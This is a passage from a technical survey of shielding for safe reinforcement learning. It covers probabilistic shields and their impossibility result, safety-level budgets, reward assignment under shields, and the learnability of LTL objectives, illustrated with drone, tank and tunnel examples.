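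The strictest rule always forbids the gap. That works here because there is always a safe way round. In models where every action has some risk, this rule often leaves the agent with no permitted actions, even when some policies meet the limit.

If the agent doesn't choose at random, the rule with memory is exact in this example, because it blocks no policy that meets the limit. Such an agent can reach the second building in only one way, so the risk it has taken on that path is all the risk its policy has taken so far. Memory is not enough when chance can lead the agent to different places.

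### Two roofs and a limit of one half

Heck and colleagues prove this with a five-state model, which can be described as a drone flight. After take-off, the wind carries the drone to a north roof or a south roof, each with probability 0.5. On either roof the drone can wait, which is safe, or fly on into a storm, where it is certain to crash. The five states are the start, the two roofs, the crash and safety. The limit on the probability of a crash is 0.5.

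| Policy | On the north roof | On the south roof | Probability of a crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | wait | wait | 0 |
| North only | fly on | wait | 0.5 |
| South only | wait | fly on | 0.5 |
| Reckless | fly on | fly on | 1 |

Heck and colleagues ask for two guarantees. Strong safety means the shield turns every policy into one that meets the limit, and strong permissiveness means the shield leaves unchanged every policy that already meets it. These guarantees correspond to the correctness and minimum interference that Alshiekh and colleagues proved for absolute shields.

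Suppose we apply a shield with both properties to the reckless policy. This policy always crashes, so the shield must change the policy's choice on at least one roof.

- Suppose the shield changes the choice on the north roof. Now apply it to the north-only policy. When this drone reaches the north roof, the shield has the same history and the same proposed choice in front of it as before, so it makes the same change. But the north-only policy meets the limit, so the shield is not strongly permissive.
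- Suppose the shield leaves the choice on the north roof alone. It must then change the choice on the south roof, or the drone would still always crash. Now apply it to the south-only policy. On the south roof the shield again has the same information as before and makes the same change. But the south-only policy also meets the limit, so again the shield is not strongly permissive.

Both cases lead to a contradiction, so no shield has both guarantees. Overruling the drone only some of the time, perhaps at random, doesn't help, because any change to a policy that meets the limit violates strong permissiveness.

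The proof also works for limits other than one half. For a limit of 0.1, suppose the drone crashes at take-off with probability 0.05, reaches each roof with probability 0.05 and otherwise lands safely. Flying on from one roof then gives a total risk of 0.1, and flying on from both gives 0.15. Heck and colleagues adjust the probabilities in this way to cover every limit strictly between 0 and 1.

### What one flight cannot reveal

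A policy's risk is an average over the whole computation tree. If the drone flies on with probability *p* from the north roof and *q* from the south roof, its risk is *p*/2 + *q*/2. When the drone is on the north roof, the shield can observe *p* but not *q*.

Heck and colleagues' shields receive the whole history, including the probabilities with which the policy chose its actions at each state along the way. But they do not receive the policy's choices at states the drone did not reach, and whether *p* is acceptable depends on those choices.

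This problem disappears when the limit is zero. A sum of non-negative numbers is zero only if each number is zero, so a shield can check each branch separately. Flying on from the north roof is then wrong whatever the policy would do on the south roof. An absolute shield can therefore have both guarantees. A probability limit above zero resembles the requirement of equal treatment in that both depend on flights that did not take place.

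### Assuming the best or the worst about the other branches

A shield can replace the missing information with an assumption. Heck and colleagues define an optimistic shield, which calculates as if the policy took the safest actions everywhere off the observed path, and a pessimistic shield, which calculates as if it took the most dangerous ones.

The optimistic shield keeps a running total called the incurred risk. At each step, it adds the increase in minimum risk caused by the policy's choice, multiplied by the probability of the path so far. It allows a choice if the total is at most the limit minus the minimum risk at the start.

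The pessimistic shield adds up the incurred safety, which measures how far the policy has stayed below the maximum risk. It allows a choice only if this total is at least the initial maximum risk minus the limit. When either shield blocks a choice, it restricts the agent to the safest actions.

Heck and colleagues give an example that can be described with a shorter row of buildings. The drone passes three of them, and each gap again has a risk of 0.1. The first two buildings also have a safe way round, but the third has only a gap, so every flight has a risk of at least 0.1. The limit is 0.2. If the drone takes every gap, the risk is 0.271 from the first building and 0.19 from the second. At the first building, the policy chooses the gap or the way round with equal probability.

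- The incurred risk is 0.5 × 0.19 + 0.5 × 0.1 − 0.1 = 0.045. The optimistic shield tolerates up to 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1, so it allows the choice.
- The incurred safety is 0.271 − (0.5 × 0.271 + 0.5 × 0.19) = 0.0405. The pessimistic shield requires at least 0.271 − 0.2 = 0.071, so it blocks the choice and sends the drone round the building.

Going round the first building with probability 1 gives an incurred safety of 0.271 − 0.19 = 0.081, which is enough. The pessimistic shield then allows every action, because even the worst flight from there has a risk of only 0.19.

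The optimistic shield fails at the second building. Suppose the drone chooses at random at the first building and always takes the gap at the second. If it went through the first gap, the second gap adds 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.09 = 0.0405, for a total of 0.0855. If it went round, the second gap adds 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.045, for a total of 0.09. Both totals are below 0.1, so the shield allows the second gap in either case. But the policy's overall risk is 0.5 × 0.271 + 0.5 × 0.19 = 0.2305, above the limit, because each total leaves out the risk that the second gap adds on the other branch.

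The optimistic shield allows flying on from either roof, so the reckless drone always crashes despite the 50% limit. The pessimistic shield blocks flying on from both roofs, so no drone ever crashes.

Heck and colleagues prove that the optimistic shield is strongly permissive but only weakly safe. Weak safety means that, along any single path, the choices the shield allows match those of some policy that meets the limit. The pessimistic shield is strongly safe but only weakly permissive. Weak permissiveness means that the shield overrules a policy only if the choices so far match those of some policy that breaks the limit. In general, the δ-shield guarantees neither weak safety nor weak permissiveness.

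### Choosing which safe policies to keep

A designer who wants strong safety can still allow more than the pessimistic shield does. Heck and colleagues call a safe shield saturated if allowing any further policy would make it unsafe. In the roof example, the designer can pick any *p* from 0 to 1 and let the drone fly on with probability at most *p* from the north roof and at most 1 − *p* from the south roof. The total risk is then at most one half. Setting *p* = 1 assigns all the risk to the north roof, and *p* = 0.5 divides it equally. Each value of *p* gives a saturated shield, and none of these shields allows everything that another one allows.

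Unlike the shields that could always allow the drone one more lap, a shield for a probability limit can be saturated, meaning that it cannot allow anything more without breaking the limit. A limit can have many saturated shields, and it does not determine which to choose. Heck and colleagues prove that a saturated shield exists for every MDP and every limit that some policy can meet. Their general proof relies on the axiom of choice and gives no method for finding one. For MDPs without loops, linear programming, a standard optimization method, can compute one.

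They also give a practical method for approaching a saturated shield. It starts with a shield that allows only the safest actions and goes through a log of past flights. For each recorded history and choice, it calculates the highest risk that any allowed policy could have if the shield also allowed that choice, and adds the choice if this risk is within the limit. The result depends on the order of the log. If a flight from the north roof comes first, the shield accepts flying on from there and later rejects flying on from the south roof. Every shield along the way is safe, and its decisions on the recorded choices agree with those of some saturated shield.

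Without a log, the designers can build the shield online, while the agent is in use. After each flight, the method considers the choices the agent proposed. The shield therefore blocks a risky choice the first time but may allow it on the next flight.

The shield must not make these updates during a flight. If it did, it would allow the drone to fly on from the north roof, because that choice fits within the limit as long as no other risky choice is allowed. If the wind had carried the drone to the south roof instead, the shield would have allowed flying on from there for the same reason. Each update passes its own check, but together they let the reckless drone crash every time.

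### How much freedom the safe shields leave

Heck and colleagues tested their shields on a slippery corridor with a pit, a device that must serve requests before its battery runs out, and two drone deliveries. The table shows the results for agents that pursued reward and ignored safety, with a limit of 0.2. "Allowed" is the expected share of the agent's choices that the shield left unchanged over 50 steps. The additive δ-shield is a variant that compares risks by their difference rather than their ratio.

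| Task | Risk without a shield | Absolute shield: allowed | Additive δ-shield: risk, allowed | Online shield: risk, allowed | Shield from a log: risk, allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 0.125 | 2% | 0.125, 74% | 0.125, 94% | 0.125, 97% |
| Battery | 0.479 | 77% | 0.479, 100% | 0.062, 87% | 0.097, 91% |
| Smaller drone task | 0.240 | 21% | 0.240, 100% | 0.160, 54% | 0.200, 66% |
| Larger drone task | 0.912 | 16% | 0.139, 92% | 0.197, 73% | 0.200, 74% |

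Every task has a risk-free policy, so the absolute shield kept the risk at zero, but in three of the four tasks it blocked most of what the agent tried to do. The additive δ-shield blocked nothing in two tasks and let the agent exceed the limit. In the larger drone task it stayed within the limit and allowed more than the new shields did, but nothing guaranteed this result. The pessimistic shield was too conservative in these tests, and the optimistic shield had no advantage over the additive δ-shield.

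The conflict in the theorem also affected agents that were already safe. In the smaller drone task, a timid agent had a risk of only 1.4% without a shield. With the limit at 20%, the shield built from a log still blocked about 15% of the agent's choices.

Heck and colleagues also built shields that base each decision only on the current state. In the larger drone task, this version allowed the reward-seeking agent no more than the absolute shield did. In the battery task, it allowed slightly more than the shield with memory, because a decision about one history also applies to every other history that ends in the same state.

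Even the slowest shield answered about 700 queries per second. The shields in the table came from logs of a million steps, but in most cases about 40,000 steps gave nearly the same freedom.

### Making the agent divide its risk in advance

The theorem applies to shields that have no information about a policy beyond the path it has followed. Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, require the agent to supply more. They add a number to each state, the safety level, which is the highest probability of a crash that the agent may still risk from there. The level at the start is the limit for the whole flight. With each choice, the agent also announces a level for every state it might reach next, subject to two conditions:

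- The average of the announced levels, weighted by the probabilities of the next states, may not exceed the current level.
- No announced level may be lower than the minimum risk in that state. A crash state therefore always has level 1.

If the agent chooses action *a* with probability *x*(*a*) in state *s* at level *q*, and announces level α(*s*′) for each next state *s*′, the first condition is

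Σₐ *x*(*a*) Σ P(*s*, *a*, *s*′) · α(*s*′) ≤ *q*

where the inner sum runs over the next states *s*′.

These conditions are enough to keep the total risk within the limit. The average level never rises from one step to the next, so it stays within the limit. Every crashed drone counts toward this average with level 1, so the share of crashed drones can't exceed the average. This holds for any number of steps, so the shield does not need a finite horizon.

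In the roof example, the drone starts at level 0.5 and must announce a level for each roof before the wind carries it to one of them. The two levels can average at most 0.5, so their sum can be at most 1. Flying on from a roof requires level 1 there. Under the north-only policy, the drone announces 1 for the north roof and 0 for the south roof, and under the south-only policy it does the reverse. A drone that tosses a coin on whichever roof it reaches announces 0.5 for both. The reckless policy would need level 1 on both roofs, which the conditions rule out.

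When the north-only drone reaches its roof, the shield can tell from its level of 1 that the drone has given up the right to fly on from the south roof. The shield in the proof of Heck and colleagues lacked this information, so the theorem does not apply. The method resembles the label *return assured*. The shield can check the two conditions on the levels at each step, so it detects a violation of either one immediately. In the enlarged model, the limit on probability is a safety property that a shield can enforce on a single path.

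The four gaps work in the same way. The drone starts at level 0.1. If it takes the first gap, the condition is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × *q* ≤ 0.1, where *q* is its level after a successful passage. So *q* must be 0, and the drone has to go round the other buildings. If it goes round the first building, it can keep its level and use it on a later gap. If it takes the first gap or goes round with equal probability, it arrives at the second building with a level of at most 0.05/0.95, or about 0.053.

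### What the agent gives up

In exchange, the agent must divide its risk among the possible outcomes before it knows which one will occur. A drone that has announced level 0 for the south roof cannot change that level when it gets there.

The agent must also be able to announce levels. Unlike an ordinary post-shield, this shield therefore needs either an agent trained in the enlarged model or someone to calculate suitable levels from the agent's complete policy. Heck and colleagues describe such methods as training policies that account for their own safety budget.

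If the minimum risks are exact, the best policy in the enlarged model has the same return as the best policy that meets the limit in the original one. In practice the designers use upper bounds on the minimum risks. As these bounds become more accurate, the return approaches the best possible value, provided that some policy has a risk strictly below the limit.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested this shield in several grid worlds, a data-streaming task and a version of Pac-Man with one ghost. The Pac-Man model had more than 100,000 states even without the coins, and the shield limited the probability of ever being caught to 1%. The shielded agents stayed within their limits throughout training and clearly outperformed two common methods that rely on training alone to keep an agent within a limit.

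The enlarged model has more states and actions, which can slow learning. In a world with a bridge over lava, an unshielded agent immediately learned to take the straight, risky route. The shielded agent took considerably longer to learn because it had to find the way across the bridge.

### Levels calculated from samples

The 2025 shield requires exact knowledge of the probabilities that matter for safety. In their 2026 work on robust shielding, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use learned ranges for these probabilities instead. They calculate the average of the announced levels, which they call violation budgets, for the worst values in those ranges. For an LTL safety formula, the crash is replaced by the states in which the formula's automaton has detected a violation.

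They prove that every policy that obeys this shield meets the limit for all probabilities within the ranges. They also prove that for every policy that meets the limit in this worst-case sense, some policy that obeys the shield earns nearly as much return, or just as much if the minimum risks are exact.

When the shield uses a simplified model, the second result requires that the sequence of simplified states and actions determine the full sequence of states. Suppose the model leaves out the parcel's weight, and a drone continues flying only when its parcel is heavy. The shield may then be unable to establish that a safe policy is safe.

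The ranges come from repeated trials of each action in a simulator. Suppose a drone flies through a gap 1,000 times without a crash, and the designers accept a 0.1% chance that the range for this gap is wrong. The standard statistical method that Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use gives a range of 0 to about 0.8% for the crash probability. With 50 unknown probabilities, the chance that at least one range is wrong is at most 50 × 0.1% = 5%, so the shield's guarantee holds with 95% confidence.

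Trials alone cannot prove that a crash is impossible, however many there are, so the designers need to know which moves are possible or assume a minimum probability for every possible move. If they know that every possible outcome has a probability of at least 1%, the 1,000 successful trials are enough to rule out a crash with the same confidence.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues compared this robust shield with a simpler one that treats the observed frequencies as the true probabilities. With small and moderate samples, the simpler shield often failed to meet the limit, although its agents earned high rewards. The robust shield met the limit in every test where it could be built. With very few samples, the ranges in a slippery version of Pac-Man were too wide for any shield to guarantee the required safety. With more samples, the ranges narrowed and the rewards approached those of a shield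 with exact probabilities. Each safety figure came from only 15 test runs per training run, too few to measure small risks, so the evidence for the robust shield is mainly the proof.

*ProSh* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) uses budgets without a model. Its shield limits the expected total cost, with later costs discounted by a factor γ per step, and replaces the calculated minimum risks with a learned estimate of the lowest achievable cost. If this estimate is never wrong by more than Δ, the expected cost exceeds the budget by at most 2Δ/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, an error of 0.01 allows an excess of up to 2, compared with budgets of 5 and 10 in the paper's tests.

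Their proof that the best safe policy remains available covers only environments where each action has a single outcome, so the agent never has to divide its budget between places like the two roofs. In two simulated running tasks, the cost stayed within the budget throughout training. In two tasks where a robot had to reach a goal among hazards, the average cost was mostly below the budget, but the variation between runs extended above it.

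## Rewards: what a formula leaves to them, and what happens when it replaces them

Every shield described so far leaves some choices to the agent, which makes them based on its rewards. Suppose a delivery drone has two routes that avoid every building, one with a return of 3 and the other with a return of 30. The formula G ¬*crash* is true of both. An LTL formula is either true or false of a trace, so it cannot rank the traces that satisfy it. A designer could add a label *earned 10* and require F *earned 10*, which would rule out the first route but would not distinguish a return of 30 from a return of 300.

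LTL cannot express an expected return either, for the same reason it cannot express the probability of a crash. If a detour's chance of yielding a reward of 11 falls from 0.5 to 0.1, its expected return falls from 5.5 to 1.1, but the same traces are still possible.

A formula also cannot trade risk for gain, which rewards do easily. If the penalty for a crash is 500 points, an extra crash risk of 1% lowers the expected reward by 5 points, and the agent will accept that risk for a shortcut worth 10. A city that wants to forbid this exchange could raise the penalty to 5,000, but the agent would still take the same risk for a shortcut worth 60. A shield that blocks the shortcut does so however many points it is worth.

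### A budget that a formula can count

There is a partial exception. LTL can limit a total cost if the costs are whole numbers and the designer fixes the budget in advance. Suppose a drone may make at most two loud manoeuvres per flight. With the label *loud*, the rule is

¬F(*loud* ∧ X F(*loud* ∧ X F *loud*))

This forbids a third loud step, which would complete a bad prefix. The rule is therefore a safety property, and its automaton only has to count to two. If each step can use several units of a budget, the automaton tracks the total and needs *B* + 1 safe states for a budget of *B* units. The method used for the tank can then build the shield.

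The method does not extend to a limit on the long-run average cost. However high the costs of the first thousand steps are, enough zero-cost steps afterwards bring the average back down, so no finite sequence of steps violates the limit. A limit on the expected total cost depends on probabilities, which the formula does not include.

### Who gets the credit for an overridden action

In shielded learning, the formula sets the limits and the agent uses its rewards to choose within them. Alshiekh and colleagues illustrate this with a self-driving car. Its designers know the traffic rules in advance and can write them in temporal logic. The agent learns the rest from rewards, such as how to arrive quickly while driving smoothly, or what a particular driver prefers. Könighofer and colleagues add that the reward function can be simpler because the agent does not have to learn what the shield enforces.

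A pre-shield fits easily into this arrangement, since the agent picks only from safe actions and receives the reward for its pick. With a post-shield, the agent may propose one action and see another carried out. Suppose the tank is at 95 litres, the agent proposes "open", the shield closes the valve, and the reward for that second is −2. The agent records −2 for "close". Alshiekh and colleagues discuss two ways to score "open":

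- The agent can record a punishment, say −10. It then learns that "open" is a bad choice here without the tank ever flooding.
- The agent can record the same −2, since proposing "open" had the same effect as proposing "close". It then has no reason to stop proposing unsafe actions.

Either way, the shield has to stay in place after training. With the first method, the agent may not have unlearned every unsafe proposal, and with the second, the final policy may well include some. Könighofer and colleagues recommend assigning the reward to the action that the shield carried out, because otherwise the agent loses the connection between actions and their results. An agent that ranks several actions can also learn more from each step. For example, if it ranks three actions and all are unsafe, it can update its estimates for those three and for the shield's replacement.

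### Why learning still converges

Some learning algorithms provably converge to the best policy in any finite MDP, given enough experience. Alshiekh and colleagues argue that a shield preserves this guarantee. The shield is a finite machine with fixed rules, so the shield and the environment together form another finite MDP, whose states pair a state of the environment with a state of the shield. A pre-shield removes the unsafe actions from this MDP, while a post-shield leaves them in but gives them the same effect as their replacements. An algorithm that converges in every finite MDP therefore converges here to the best policy the shield permits.

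This argument requires the agent to observe the shield's state as well as the environment's. Suppose an agent controlling a water tank sees only the water level. When it proposes "close" at 50 litres, the valve sometimes closes and sometimes stays open, depending on how long it has been open. The agent cannot tell these cases apart. If a rule concerns only the present moment and the current label contains everything the abstraction needs, the shield needs no memory and the problem does not arise.

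The shield must also choose replacement actions by a fixed rule. The rule may pick among safe actions at random, as long as the probabilities never change. The argument therefore does not cover shields that designers repair or recompute during training. It also does not establish how long learning takes, and it gives no convergence guarantee for algorithms that lack a convergence proof of their own, including many that use neural networks.

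### What happened in the experiments

Alshiekh and colleagues tested their shields on four kinds of task. In two grid worlds, a robot had to visit colored regions in a fixed order. The 9-by-9 grid had walls and four bombs, and the robot was not allowed to stay on a bomb for more than two steps in a row. In the 15-by-9 grid, an opponent circled the center. The robot used Q-learning, which keeps a table of the estimated return for every state and action. Computing the shields took two seconds or less.

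Only the unshielded robots had negative scores, and the shielded ones tended to learn faster. In the larger grid, the shielded robot found the best path only if it submitted a ranking of three actions and received no punishment for unsafe proposals. With punishments, or with a single proposed action, it learned a worse path. In the smaller grid, Alshiekh and colleagues tried a large penalty for violations instead of a shield. The robot with this penalty did not reach the top score, but the shielded robot and an unshielded robot with the ordinary penalty did.

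The simulated car had to drive clockwise around a block without hitting a wall. A neural network chose among eight headings, and the shield's only input was which side of the car was within 60 pixels of a wall. The shielded car never crashed, and it learned faster than the unshielded car, which was still crashing at the end of training.

In the Atari game Seaquest, the shield enforced two rules: the submarine had to surface before its oxygen ran out, and it could not surface with plenty of oxygen and no divers on board. The agent learned from screen images alone, while the shield read the oxygen, depth and number of divers from the simulator. The submarine never broke the rules, but its score was no better than without a shield. For the water tank, Alshiekh and colleagues made energy use depend on the water level in a way that created several local optima. Agents found the best policy with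 or without a shield, but they found it much faster with one.

Könighofer and colleagues use a similar design in their demonstration with two drones, in which a pre-shield guards against every move the second drone could make. The agent earns a reward for reaching the target, loses points for a collision and loses a little for every step. It learns with proximal policy optimization, a standard neural-network method. They averaged the results over five training runs of about 120,000 steps each.

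The shield made training safe and much faster, whereas the unshielded agent collided many times before it learned to avoid the other drone. But both agents ended with similar rewards, so the shield did not improve the final policy. When the danger lay on the shortest route, as in the wind demonstration, a shield that allowed no risk lowered the final reward.

Könighofer and colleagues warn that a shield can also slow learning. A strict shield may keep the agent from exploring enough to find the best policy, and experience of unsafe states can help an agent generalize. Results from a cruise-control task in *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (2023) suggest that it also matters when designers add the shield. An agent that received a shield only after training had an average cost of 11,371 when the shield picked replacement actions at random. Choosing the lowest-cost replacements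 reduced the cost by only 5% and raised the number of interventions from 13.5 to 17.4. An agent that trained with the shield had a cost of 6,912, 39% below the result with random replacements.

### Shields that weigh the cost of interference

Minimum interference treats an override as either necessary or forbidden. In *Run-Time Optimization for Learned Controllers through Quantitative Games* (2019), Guy Avni and colleagues proposed a shield that instead weighs the benefit of an override against the interference. *Adaptive Shielding under Uncertainty* (2020) illustrates such a shield with a traffic-light controller designed to keep the total waiting time in a city low. The controller may do badly when traffic from one direction is unusually dense, and the shield can then reduce waiting by changing the lights. The shield's model has one cost function for poor performance and another for interference,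 which can assign a cost of 1 to every changed action.

Suppose changing a light would save the waiting cars 40 seconds in total. The shield changes the light if its designers count one interference as equal to 30 seconds of waiting, but not if they count it as equal to 60. Both choices are safe, and a formula cannot express this comparison, so the shield is in effect using a reward function in addition to the formula.

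Even for ordinary safety shields, someone has to decide which safe action should replace an unsafe one. *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications* (2025) notes that a shield that keeps each intervention small gives no guarantee about long-run performance, and calls choosing the best replacement an open problem.

### Turning a formula into rewards

Some researchers go further and train the agent on the formula itself, without any other reward. The agent's goal is then to maximize the probability that its trace satisfies φ. Good reward functions are hard to write, whereas short formulas describe many standard tasks. *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) gives the example of a cart that has to balance a pole, for which the formula is G *up*. For a pendulum that has to swing up and stay there, the formula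 is F G *up*.

A learning algorithm still needs a numerical reward at every step, and an automaton can supply it. The usual choice is a Büchi automaton, because the formula may contain liveness requirements, which a safety automaton cannot capture. Some transitions of a Büchi automaton are accepting, and the automaton accepts a trace if the run takes accepting transitions infinitely often. The designer runs this automaton alongside the environment, lets the agent observe the states of both, and gives the agent a reward for each accepting transition.

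An agent that maximizes such rewards may not maximize the probability of satisfying the formula. Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2018), in *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, compare two policies. One is certain to produce an accepting transition every ten steps. The other has a 0.5 probability of producing one at every step and a 0.5 probability of never producing any. The first satisfies the formula with probability 1 and earns an average of 0.1 per step. The second satisfies it with probability only 0.5 but earns an average of 0.5 per step, so the agent chooses it.

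### Two landing pads and a faulty translation

Dorsa Sadigh and colleagues published the first translation of this type in 2014. They used Rabin automata, which have one or more pairs (*B*, *G*) of sets of transitions. The automaton accepts a run if, for at least one pair, the run takes transitions from *B* only finitely often and transitions from *G* infinitely often. Sadigh and colleagues picked one pair, gave a reward for its *G* transitions and imposed a penalty for its *B* transitions. They claimed that if some policy satisfies the formula with probability one, then for some pair, every policy that maximizes the return also satisfies it with probability one, provided the penalty is large enough and the discount factor is close enough to 1.

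Hahn and colleagues refuted this with a world of four cells, which can be described as a drone flight. The cells form a square. The drone starts in one corner, the two neighboring corners are landing pads, and the corner opposite the start is a no-fly zone. The action "rest" keeps the drone where it is. The action "go" takes it to the other cell in its row with probability *p* and otherwise to the other cell in its column. The requirement is to settle on either pad for good and never enter the no-fly zone:

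(F G *pad 1* ∨ F G *pad 2*) ∧ G ¬*no-fly*

The drone can satisfy this by going once and then resting on whichever pad it reaches. But the automaton has one pair for each pad, and the designer has to choose in advance which pair to reward. Suppose the designer chooses the pair for pad 1 and *p* is one half. A drone that lands on pad 2 then does best to take off again, which returns it to the start half the time and sends it into the no-fly zone the other half. The probability *x* of ending up on pad 1 satisfies *x* = ½ + ½ · ½ · *x*, so *x* is two thirds. Choosing the pair for pad 2 gives the same result. In general, the best probabilities for the two pairs are 1/(2 − *p*) and 1/(1 + *p*), although resting on the first pad reached succeeds every time.

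Hahn and colleagues made two corrections to the translation, the first of which was to replace the Rabin automaton with a limit-deterministic Büchi automaton. This automaton requires a single guess about what will happen and is deterministic afterwards. The agent can make the guess when it knows which pad it has reached, so the designer does not have to choose a pad in advance. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) uses the same kind of automaton, on the grounds that the Rabin condition is difficult, if not impossible, to translate into a reward.

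Second, they changed the rewards so that each accepting transition ends the run with a small probability 1 − ζ, and only such an ending earns a reward. A run with infinitely many accepting transitions ends this way with probability 1, however rare they are. For a run with only ten, the probability is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10%, when ζ = 0.99, and about 0.1% when ζ = 0.9999. In the comparison above, the policy with an accepting transition every ten steps now earns the reward with probability 1, and the other policy with probability 0.5.

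Hahn and colleagues prove that for every finite MDP there is a threshold such that, for any ζ above it, an agent that maximizes this reward also maximizes the probability of satisfying the formula. In one test, the agent had to choose between a path that had many accepting transitions but ended in failure and a path that had none at first but ended in success. With a low ζ, the agent rated the two paths equally, and it reliably chose the right one only when ζ was close to 1. The threshold depends on how many accepting transitions a run may take before it settles down and on how much worse the second-best policy is, neither of which an agent in an unknown environment knows.

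### Two tunnels and no safe number of attempts

Yang and colleagues proved that no better translation can remove this kind of difficulty. They used a standard criterion, "probably approximately correct" (PAC). The designer chooses a tolerance ε and a failure probability δ. After *N* steps in the environment, the agent must, with probability at least 1 − δ, have a policy whose probability of success is within ε of the best possible. *N* may depend on ε, δ and the numbers of states and actions, but not on the environment's transition probabilities, because the agent doesn't know them.

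They prove that an LTL formula is learnable in this sense if and only if it is finitary, which means that, for some fixed N, the first N steps of any trace determine whether it satisfies the formula. "The drone arrives within 100 steps" is finitary. F *target* and G ¬*crash* are not, since a drone that has not yet arrived or crashed may still do so.

Their counterexample fits a drone in front of two tunnels, one leading to the target and the other to a cave with no way out. The drone does not know which is which, and it has to keep trying one or the other. Each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and otherwise the wind pushes the drone back. The best policy keeps trying the right tunnel and reaches the target with probability one, however small *p* is. A drone that keeps trying the wrong tunnel never reaches the target.

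The drone learns nothing about which tunnel is which until it enters one. The chance that *N* attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)ᴺ, and the drone must then guess. In at least one of the two possible worlds, that guess is wrong at least half the time. To keep the probability of a wrong policy below δ in both worlds, *N* must be at least log(2δ)/log(1 − *p*). The table shows this minimum for δ = 0.1.

| Probability of getting into a tunnel | Attempts needed, at least |
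|---|---|
| 0.1 | 16 |
| 0.01 | 161 |
| 0.001 | 1,609 |
| 0.000001 | about 1.6 million |

No number of attempts is enough for every *p*, because *p* can be arbitrarily small. If *p* is one in ten million, there is about a 90% chance that the drone has still learned nothing after a million attempts. The same two tunnels show that the safety formula G ¬*cave* is not learnable. Yang and colleagues construct a similar pair of worlds for any other formula that is not finitary.

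A deadline limits how much a wrong guess can matter. Suppose the drone has 100 steps and the designer accepts a tolerance of 0.01. If *p* is one in ten million, even the best policy arrives in time with a probability of only 0.00001, so a wrong guess is well within the tolerance. The choice of tunnel matters only if *p* is above about 0.0001, and then about 16,000 attempts are enough. Discounting rewards has the same effect, because an arrival far in the future is worth almost nothing.

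Yang and colleagues also tested several existing algorithms, including the one by Hahn and colleagues, with values of *p* from 0.1 down to 0.001. As *p* fell, the number of steps needed to find a good policy 90% of the time rose steeply, as the theorem predicts.

Shields avoid this problem because the designer supplies, in the abstraction, the information about which moves can lead to harm, so the agent does not have to discover it by trial and error. The agent learns only from its discounted rewards, for which PAC algorithms exist.

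### Changing the objective

Researchers who want to train on formulas can change either the objective or the guarantee. The simplest change is to use only finitary formulas, but these can become long because LTL has no built-in way to count steps. Yang and colleagues point out that "*a* holds for 100 steps" takes a conjunction of 100 terms. Some researchers have therefore designed more compact languages for such requirements.

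Another option is to give less weight to the distant future. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2023), in *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable*, prove that an objective is learnable if it is uniformly continuous, meaning that for any tolerance there is a number of steps after which the rest of the trace can't change the score by more than that tolerance. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, everything after step 917 adds less than 0.01. The score for F *target* is not uniformly continuous, because reaching the target can change it from 0 to 1 at any step, however late. The paper applies its result to a discounted variant of LTL and to reward machines, small automata that let the reward depend on what has happened so far.

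With a discounted objective, however, the agent may choose a different policy. Suppose one route reaches the target at once with probability 0.6 and otherwise never, and another always reaches it after 100 steps. The second route is more likely to satisfy F *target*. But with a discount factor of 0.99, its value is only 0.37, compared with 0.6 for the first, so the agent takes the first. A factor closer to 1 would correct this case, but no single factor works for all environments. According to *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026), practical progress on complex LTL tasks has nevertheless come from rewards based on relaxed versions of the logic, such as this discounted one.

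### Changing the guarantee

Alternatively, the designer can keep the formula and accept less certainty. One option is an algorithm that reports a limit on how far its policy can fall short of the best one, although Yang and colleagues note that this limit may be 1, which guarantees nothing. Another is to supply a lower bound on the transition probabilities. If *p* is known to be at least 0.001, the drone can stop after 1,609 attempts with a 10% risk of choosing wrongly.

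Without such knowledge, an algorithm can still find the best policy in the limit. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives via Optimality-Preserving Translation* (Le, Wagner and colleagues, 2024) proves this by translating formulas into average rewards. Its example is a car that should visit a petrol station exactly once. A reward that depends only on the current move cannot express this. A car that makes the visit and then stays at home forever receives the same long-run average as a car that never goes out, because a single visit does not affect that average. A reward machine solves the problem because it counts the visits and gives a reward of 1 per step only while the count is one. Le and colleagues show that a suitable reward machine exists for every LTL formula, even if the designer does not know the transition probabilities. They then approximate the average reward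 through a series of discounted problems whose discount factors approach 1.

In *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (2026), Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues object that this method does not indicate when the best policy emerges. Their own algorithm learns to reach a set of target states, a task to which the general LTL problem can be reduced. In stage *k*, it assumes that every possible move has a probability of at least 1/2ᵏ. It then collects enough data that, if the assumption holds, it finds a policy within 1/2ᵏ of the best with a probability of at least 1 − 1/2ᵏ.

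The first stages may assume too much, but the assumption eventually becomes true. If *p* is 0.001 in the tunnel example, it becomes true at stage 10, because 1/2¹⁰ is just below 0.001. The tolerance also shrinks until it is smaller than the gap between the best policy and the next best, after which only the best policy is good enough. The failure probabilities from stage 10 onwards add up to 1/512, so with a probability of more than 99.8% every policy from that stage on is the best one. Palasamudram and colleagues prove that in any finite environment the algorithm makes only finitely many mistakes, with probability one. In their tests on standard benchmarks, the best policies emerged quickly. But a designer who does not know *p* cannot tell that the assumption became true at stage 10, and so still cannot stop training at any point with a guarantee.

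### Separating safety from goals again

In larger environments, the main obstacle is often rare rewards. If a robot earns its first reward only after completing a whole task, random exploration may never produce one. *Automaton Constrained Q-Learning* (Manganaris, Giammarino and Qureshi, 2025) addresses this by extracting from each state of the automaton a condition that must hold to avoid failure and a list of places the robot must reach to make progress. The agent learns one function that predicts reward and another that predicts whether an action will ever lead to a violation. It then picks the action with the highest predicted reward among those the second function rates as safe. It also learns from failed attempts by treating the place it reached as the goal.

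They compared this method in simulation with two others. One trains a separate skill for each goal and penalizes unsafe steps. The other uses a reward machine and ends a run when it becomes unsafe. The table gives the percentage of successful runs for a simulated quadcopter after five million training steps.

| Task | Automaton constrained Q-learning | Separate skills | Reward machine |
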